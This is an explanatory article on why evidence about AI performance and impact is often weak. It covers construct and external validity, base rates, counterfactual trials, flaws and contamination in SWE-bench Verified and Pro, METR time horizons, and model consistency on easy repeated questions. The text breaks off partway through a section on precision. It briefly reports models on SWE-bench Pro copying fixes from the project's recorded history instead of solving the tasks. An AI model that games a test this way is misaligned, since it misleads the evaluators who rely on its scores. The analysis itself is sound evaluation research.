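# Evidence on how well AI systems work and what they do to society: why it is often weak, incomplete and tied to its setting

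## From a test result to a claim about the world

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out how well it does a task and what good or harm comes of using it. Developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark might be a few hundred exam questions with an answer key. Hospitals, companies and universities also run trials, and some authorities collect records of accidents and complaints. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, usually needs to know what the system will do in a particular setting, when used by the people who work there, some time after the test. Usually nobody has measured this directly, so they have to infer it from evidence that other people gathered under other conditions.

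The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tests can overestimate or underestimate a system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hasty deployment and over-reliance among the consequences of overestimating a system. Underestimating one can make people complacent about safety or lead them to miss beneficial uses.

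### The chain of inference

Suppose a company sells a program that examines X-rays of wrists and marks the ones with a fracture, and suppose the program was right about 90% of the images in the company's test. A hospital that buys it hopes to send fewer patients home with a broken wrist. Between the 90% and the hope lie five separate claims:

1. The test is sound: the images, the answer key and the scoring really do measure the detection of fractures.
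2. The result repeats, both on a second run and on a fresh batch of similar images.
3. The result holds in another place, with this hospital's patients and X-ray machines.
4. The result holds when people use the system. Doctors notice the marks, accept the right ones and overrule the wrong ones.
5. Using the system changes outcomes, so that patients fare better than they would have without it.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be false while the earlier ones are true. For example, the program might work well in a hospital but change nothing, because the doctors there were already catching every fracture.

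Medicine has used a similar ladder since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury sorted studies of medical imaging into six levels: technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, changes in diagnosis, changes in treatment, patients' health, and costs to society. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of methods for judging diagnostic tests, they held that every level is necessary but none is sufficient alone. Most of the published evidence on AI is at the lower levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe as of March 2023. About a third of the products had no peer-reviewed paper, and only 31% had one that looked beyond the software's own performance to its effect on diagnosis, treatment, health or costs.

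Good evidence for each link in an argument may still not support the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that the studies usually come from different people and that someone else later combines them into an argument. One study may test a bare language model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while another examines memos from a research tool after lawyers have reviewed them. Both concern "legal work", but neither provides a premise for the other because they differ in the system, the task and what is measured. Reynolds grants that the theory of educational testing already requires, in principle, support for connecting such studies, but in practice a shared term tends to hide the gap. A local study can also make the benchmark unnecessary. If the hospital tests the wrist program on its own patients with its own doctors, the company's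 90% figure hardly matters to it.

### Whether the test is sound and the result repeats

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a language model can handle large numbers. This example comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing those benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity.

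The gap can be wider when the output concerns a person. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer whose system predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer takes a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence. But people also leave because of bad conditions or a better offer, so the employer can be wrong about an applicant's diligence even when the forecast is accurate.

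A program may also score well on a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. If most of the images of fractured wrists in a collection came from one clinic, whose machine leaves a faint mark in the corner, a program could score well by detecting the mark instead of the fractures. Evaluators commonly split one collection at random into training and test sets, which doesn't reveal the problem because the mark appears in both.

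People often use accuracy, reliability and robustness loosely, but the terms have different meanings. Accuracy is how close a system's answers come to the truth, or to what evaluators accept as the truth. On a benchmark, it is usually the share of answers that are right. Reliability is how consistently a system gives the right result when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly. A program that checks images for broken wrists is unreliable if it gives different answers for the same image. Robustness is how well performance holds up under errors, unusual inputs, changed conditions or attack. The wrist program lacks robustness if it fails when someone uploads a dim or tilted image. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines the three terms separately, while *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts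 robustness as one part of reliability.

Average accuracy can hide large differences in consistency. For example, two systems might each get 80% of their attempts right over ten tasks. System A always succeeds on the same eight tasks and fails on the other two, while System B succeeds on each task four times out of five. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over the tasks. System A scores 1, the maximum, and System B scores 0.36. People who work with A can learn which two tasks not to give it, but those who work with B have to check everything. If B's attempts are independent, it will get a given task right five times in a row only about a third of the time.

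A score also depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. A confidence interval is the range of true values that the data are compatible with, at a stated level such as 95%. If the wrist program is right on 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so another program that scores 87 out of 100 may be just as good. With 900 right out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

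The right interval also depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work that the agency released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the wider population are larger, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Neither kind of interval accounts for a faulty answer key or for a hospital that was not in the sample.

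### The same system in another place

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, places, times and uses other than those studied. For example, a trial with volunteers who use chatbots every day may be a poor guide to how the same tool would affect people who have never used a chatbot.

One common reason a result does not transfer to a new setting is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a different make of X-ray machine from the one that produced the training images. The inputs may also look the same while their relation to the outcome changes, which is harder to notice. For example, a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment may become less accurate after the clinic starts sending reminders, even though the patients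 are the same. Mukundan and colleagues add that neither a large dataset nor a demographically balanced one is enough to establish that a result will transfer. That also requires knowing how the two settings differ in their patients, in how common the disease is, and in how staff take and record measurements.

How common the disease is matters even if the system behaves identically everywhere. The base rate is how common the thing to be detected is in the group that the system checks. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. The doctor who sees an alarm, though, wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on all three:

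positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In one group 1% have the condition, and in the other 20% do.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
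| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| People without the condition | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The test is the same in both columns. Where the condition is rare, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because even a small error rate among 9,900 healthy people produces far more alarms than the 100 people who are ill. Accuracy does not reveal this problem. It is 90% in both groups, and at the lower base rate a "test" that never raised an alarm would reach 99%. In the low-risk group, improving specificity would help more than improving sensitivity, since 99% specificity would make nearly half of the alarms correct, compared with about 9% under perfect sensitivity.

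Even people whose work depends on this find it hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. The share of wrong answers ranged from 65% on the easiest problem to 93% on the hardest. The sample was small, and the problems used percentages, which earlier research had found harder than counts of people. The usual mistake, an understandable one, is to read the sensitivity printed in the manual as the chance that a positive result is right.

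The example simplifies by treating sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test, as most textbooks do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that both can in practice vary with how common the disease is. Fractures may be easier to detect at a hospital that sees many severe ones than at a clinic that sees mostly hairline cracks.

Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases (higher sensitivity) but also produces more false alarms (lower specificity). The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, ten broken wrists and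 ten sound ones can be paired in 100 ways, and if the broken wrist has the higher score in 85 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Because the AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it is convenient for comparing systems but of little use to a hospital that wants to know how many of its alarms will be false.

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the wrist program goes into use in January, and missed fractures fall from 40 in the year before to 30 in the year after. The program may have caused the drop, or the winter may have been mild and fewer people slipped on ice, or the hospital may have hired another radiologist. A claim of impact compares what happened with the counterfactual, the evaluators' term for what would have happened without the system. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a guide from the UK government, rates before-and-after comparisons as a weak estimate of the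 counterfactual, especially when there is only one measurement before and one after.

Comparing doctors who use the program with doctors who do not can also mislead, because the first to adopt it may be the most careful, and would have missed fewer fractures anyway. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people in a study, or in one arm of it, differ from those outside it.

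Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes. A randomised controlled trial can still estimate the average effect across a group, though not the effect on each individual. Chance alone decides who gets the system, so keen doctors and icy weeks are spread about equally between the two groups, and the average outcome in the group without the system estimates what would have happened to the other group without it. *Impact evaluation*, from the UK's College of Policing, recommends such trials to police forces that try out AI and describes the system as the only expected difference between the groups.

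Chance can still leave the groups uneven in any one trial, particularly a small one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists further weaknesses of AI trials: people in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and a company may update the model partway through.

A randomised trial can still measure the wrong thing. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries of patients' records save doctors time. Such a trial shows a gain in efficiency, but not whether the summaries leave out something that matters later. Time spent on notes and the quality of the notes are process measures, which describe how people did the work. An outcome measure records what happened to people as a result, such as whether the patient recovered.

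The trial also tests the system and its users together. If doctors quietly corrected the program's mistakes, a good result only supports using the program with those doctors. A trial in one hospital shows what effect the program had there, but applying the result to another hospital still requires an argument about how the two differ.

### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

A study may find no harm because it was unable to detect any. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that around half of scientific papers wrongly present a statistically non-significant result as showing no effect. Such a result means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, and they might be equally unsurprising if there were a large one.

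The remedy Halsey describes is to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Suppose five extra missed fractures per 1,000 patients would be unacceptable. A small trial of the wrist program gives an interval from 12 fewer to 14 more, and a large one from 2 fewer to 3 more. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the large trial's interval excludes five extra missed fractures. That makes it good evidence against serious harm, while the small trial provides almost no evidence.

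*Missing data as data* explains the rule of three for rare events. If an event never occurs in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to about 3/n. This is because, with a true rate p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if none of 300 patients is injured, the result is still compatible with a rate of 1%, or 100 injuries among 10,000 patients.

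The rule assumes that somebody would have recorded the event. If a hospital does not routinely follow up patients it sent home, it will record few missed fractures, however many the program misses. Similarly, a small trial that finds no significant improvement does not show that a system is useless.

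## Coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Programming ability is harder to test than it looks, even though anyone can run a program and see whether it works. From 2024 the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects ("SWE" stands for software engineering). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created the set, but in February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

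### How the test works

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people also discuss changes to it. A user who finds a fault opens an "issue" that describes it in ordinary words. A developer writes a fix and submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code or ask for changes. A pull request often includes tests, short programs that run the code and check that it behaves as it should.

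Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from an already resolved issue in one of 12 Python projects, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch, which is a set of edits. A scoring program then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

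Grading fixes with a project's own tests needs no human graders, and the problems are ones that real users had. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to make them accept other correct solutions. OpenAI found that some tests rejected correct fixes, that some issues were too vague to show what the tests checked, and that some tests failed only because of the installed version of Python. These flaws made models look worse than they were.

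According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used skill at software engineering to judge whether a model had reached the "medium" level of risk for acting autonomously. A test that understates this skill could make a model look safer than it is. So OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers on each, and kept 500. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the number of reviewers at 93 in its guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*.

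A score on the 500 tasks also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test machines and usage limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed. Developers have also left out tasks that would not run on their machines, so GPT-5's reported score covers 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489. These omissions matter much less, as Epoch AI calculates that dropping 16 troublesome tasks would change one model's score by a tenth of a point.

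### Correct fixes that fail

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, after much faster gains earlier. The slowdown could have come from limits in the models' ability or from unfair problems in the benchmark. To find out, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

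| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the task never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of how a piece of software fits together, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to show that a value is, for instance, text or a number. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, but the hidden tests import the function by name. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import fails before any diagram is checked, and the model gets no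 credit even though it may have solved the user's problem completely.

The wide tests are unfair because they check for fixes the task description doesn't request. In one task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the task description covers only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

If no model can fairly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, is about 405 tasks, roughly 13 below that maximum. The faulty tasks may therefore account for most of the 19 points between the best score and 100%.

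OpenAI audited only the tasks where it expected to find problems, so its finding that 59% were broken applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not examine the other 362 tasks, so the audit supports a figure of at least 16% for the whole. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The calculated ceiling is also less certain than it seems, because OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible.

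### Answers the models had seen before

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to it because the issues and their fixes are public, and AI developers train their models on public code. A model trained on this material can score higher than one trained without it, even if it has not memorised every answer.

OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests required an option with a name that the description did not give. The model recalled that Django had introduced an option of that name around that version, and decided to add it.

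OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach as it went. Another model judged how much the answers contained beyond what the questions had given away. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it, since a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it without having seen it.

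Contamination can help a model pass narrow tests. A model working only from the description will fail the pylint task unless it happens to choose the right name, whereas a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce that name. OpenAI found signs that models with prior exposure were more likely to succeed for this reason. Such tasks reward memorization, and they have more influence on which model ranks first as the leading models approach the benchmark's ceiling.

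A model that scores 80.9% solved about 97% of the sound tasks if it failed all 82 faulty ones. It solved about 89% if it passed 31 of the faulty tasks, the number OpenAI gives for GPT-5.2, and about 77% if it somehow passed all 82. Even these figures may overstate the model's ability, because memory may have helped on the sound tasks too. Nothing in the audit suggests that the models were poor programmers, but the benchmark could no longer distinguish a good one from a very good one.

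### Fixes that pass and that maintainers would refuse

A patch can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and had them review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The patches came from five models, and all but 31 had passed the automated tests. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers which patches people had written.

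The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. Reviewers evidently differ in taste, or have become stricter. METR therefore counted 68% approval as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still on average 24.2 points below the automated score (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 29 points), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches, but even a fairly large error in that figure would not eliminate the gap.

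Some of the rejected patches broke other code or did not really solve the problem, but the tests missed this. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This is a question of construct validity, because the tests measure whether the code behaves correctly in the situations they cover, which is only part of what matters to someone who will have to maintain the code for years.

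METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since had several successors. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. The gap ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. METR had only one maintainer for pytest, so that person's standards may explain part of the gap there.

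The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

METR also looked for the kind of error that OpenAI had reported and found almost none. Maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, which covered 27 issues, and judged a failed patch to be valid on only one issue. OpenAI had found faults in 82 of 138 problems. The two results come from different samples. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which tends to filter out fair problems, because the model solves them, and leave unfair ones. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. METR did not pick them at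 random, and they covered only three projects, which did not include pylint or sympy.

The reviewers also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether the task was fair, while METR's maintainers assessed whether a particular patch was good. A bad patch on an unfair task therefore counts as a fault in OpenAI's study and as a correct rejection in METR's. With only 27 issues, the rate of one in 27 (3.7%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 19%.

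This matters for METR's main result because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would have refused. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR thought, the true gap is somewhat smaller. Some gap would remain, since maintainers also approved a smaller share of the AI patches that passed than of the human patches.

SWE-bench Verified probably understates a model's ability to work out how to fix a bug, at least where contamination has not raised the score. But the same score can overstate how often a project leader could merge the model's first draft unread. A leader who tried this could expect to be disappointed about half the time, at least with models of that generation.

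### The replacement

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder test of the same design, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

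The day after the recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported the results of an outside audit of the full set. The audit put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, partly because some tests expected the exact names that the original developers had chosen.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in mid-June the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the solution from the project's recorded history instead of working it out. (Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before the model starts.) OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When a new test replaced SWE-bench Pro, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and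 overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73. A buyer who relied on SWE-bench Pro alone would have missed one of the strongest systems.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic screen flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review with five human engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). One task's description asked for a single space but its hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

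The best model scored 80.3%, more than it could have if broken tasks were impossible to pass. The highest possible score would then have been 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents judged broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lax tests, which let incomplete fixes through, explain some of these passes. The agents found such tests in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69), too few to explain all the passes. Lucky guesses and copied or remembered solutions probably explain the rest. By the agents' count, the model could have solved anywhere from 73% to 100% of the sound tasks.

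OpenAI did not name a successor this time. It attributes the faults to the fact that people wrote these issues and tests during long conversations with one another, and left much of what a developer needed to know out of the issues. It now wants experienced programmers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. That costs more, though checking has become cheaper because AI agents can now find many of the faults that once took large teams of reviewers to find. OpenAI has a stake in tests that rank its own products, but it published its examples in detail, and its findings are consistent with those of the earlier outside audit.

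### Measuring ability by the length of the task

A percentage cannot go above 100, and models came close to the practical limit of both benchmarks within months of their becoming standard. METR uses a scale without that limit. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b × log t))

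Here t is the time a person needs, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's results. The time horizon is the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. A model with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually a larger share of shorter tasks.

A system's time horizon also depends on the grader. When METR applied the method to its study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automated tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. Both numbers are rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than a system's horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

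Even this scale became imprecise for the most capable models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly exhausted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls forecasting in January that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

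METR therefore built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports the results. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This is strong evidence of real progress during the same months that both SWE-bench versions lost credibility.

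The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in human completion times and for some people failing the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers got the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

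Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A larger uncertainty is how fast models are improving at work that no program can grade. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show faster progress are mostly about programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the tasks are convenient both for testing models and for training them, since developers can reward a model for each correct answer. Benchmarks therefore tend to test the kind of work at which models improve fastest.

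METR tried to go beyond this in its November report. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models are "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

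Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the charts mislead people about real work. Naam compared horizons at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside the companies. Estimates derived from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates were extrapolated from another index of ability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The direction is more believable, because OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. An employee's request may be vague, depend on things only colleagues know, or turn out to be impossible, whereas METR timed people completing most of its tasks, so those tasks are known to be possible.

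## Easy questions asked repeatedly: what an average score leaves out

Much of the work people want to give AI is easy but has to be done right every time. Coding benchmarks are a poor guide to such work, because they consist of hard problems and usually give a model one attempt at each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people typically answer in about a minute. For one question, a model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. For another, it has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right on every one of several tries, across four versions of a question, the average for the same five fell to 86%.

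### Choosing the questions

The researchers, who work at Google, began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They sorted these into types and wrote new questions of each type. Each question had to require no expertise and be so simple that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd. At least one of five models, each given four tries, also had to get it wrong. The researchers then wrote variants that kept the task but changed details such as the names or the picture, and used only those that at least one of seven models got wrong.

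Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other help. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped it and its variants. An audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys removed many more, leaving 136 families of four questions.

People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that survived, below the best models' scores on a single try. The researchers attributed all of these errors to human slips. They did not ask people to repeat a question or try its variants, so a person held to the models' standard might also score below 86%.

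The researchers chose questions that some model had failed, so a model that scores 97% probably gets fewer than 3% of everyday easy questions wrong. The selection could also tilt the ranking. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, but they may share weaknesses with older models from the same company. Of the seven models used to select variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so weaknesses peculiar to OpenAI's models had less chance of getting into the test. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places. They may be better, but the selection may also have helped them.

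### The mathematics of repeated tries

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its tries are independent, it will get k tries in a row right with probability pᵏ. When p = 0.97, this probability is about 0.86 for five tries and 0.61 for sixteen.

In practice, p differs from question to question. The share of questions that a model gets right k times in a row is the average of pᵏ across questions, which is always at least the kth power of the average p. The more the errors cluster on certain questions, the higher this share is. Two invented models, both right 97% of the time over 100 questions, illustrate the extremes. Model C always fails the same three questions and never fails the others, while Model D has a 3% chance of failing each question.

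| Tries in a row | Model C: questions always right | Model D: questions always right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% |
| 16 | 97% | 61% |
| 100 | 97% | 5% |

The two models also need different remedies. Asking each question three times and taking the most common answer would remove most of Model D's errors but none of Model C's.

Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four picked at random from the six are all right is C(c,4) ÷ C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, and estimates the chance of getting all 16 tries right (four at each question). A single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score from 1 to 1/3.

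| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right if every try were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is pᵏ with k = 16. Every model did much better than that, so the errors cluster, though not as completely as Model C's. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

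A model that failed one question did not reliably fail similar ones. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. Someone who finds that a model works on one version of a task could therefore still see it fail on the next. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were few errors on the other three questions. Given the flawed coding tests, one might suspect that this variant was faulty too. It had passed the audit, but the people in the human trial never saw the variants.

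### Why most of the errors are visual

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the errors and was also one of the models tested, but when a Google model repeated the sorting, the share from misread pictures was 72%.

This is partly because 58% of the test questions include a picture. But the models were also less consistent on those questions. The nine best models got all 16 tries right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of families with pictures.

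Extra reasoning helps much less with pictures than with mathematics and rule-following. Many models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often set how much they do so. Raising this setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3.1 points on vision. This is probably because a model can catch a slip in a calculation by going through it again, whereas a model that has misread a picture keeps reasoning from the same mistake.

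People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on the picture questions and worst on those that involved mathematics, rules or language. How easy a question seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. The errors can also be hard to spot, because in about 40% of failures the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

### How precise the scores are

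A score from a limited number of questions has a standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of similar questions to another:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

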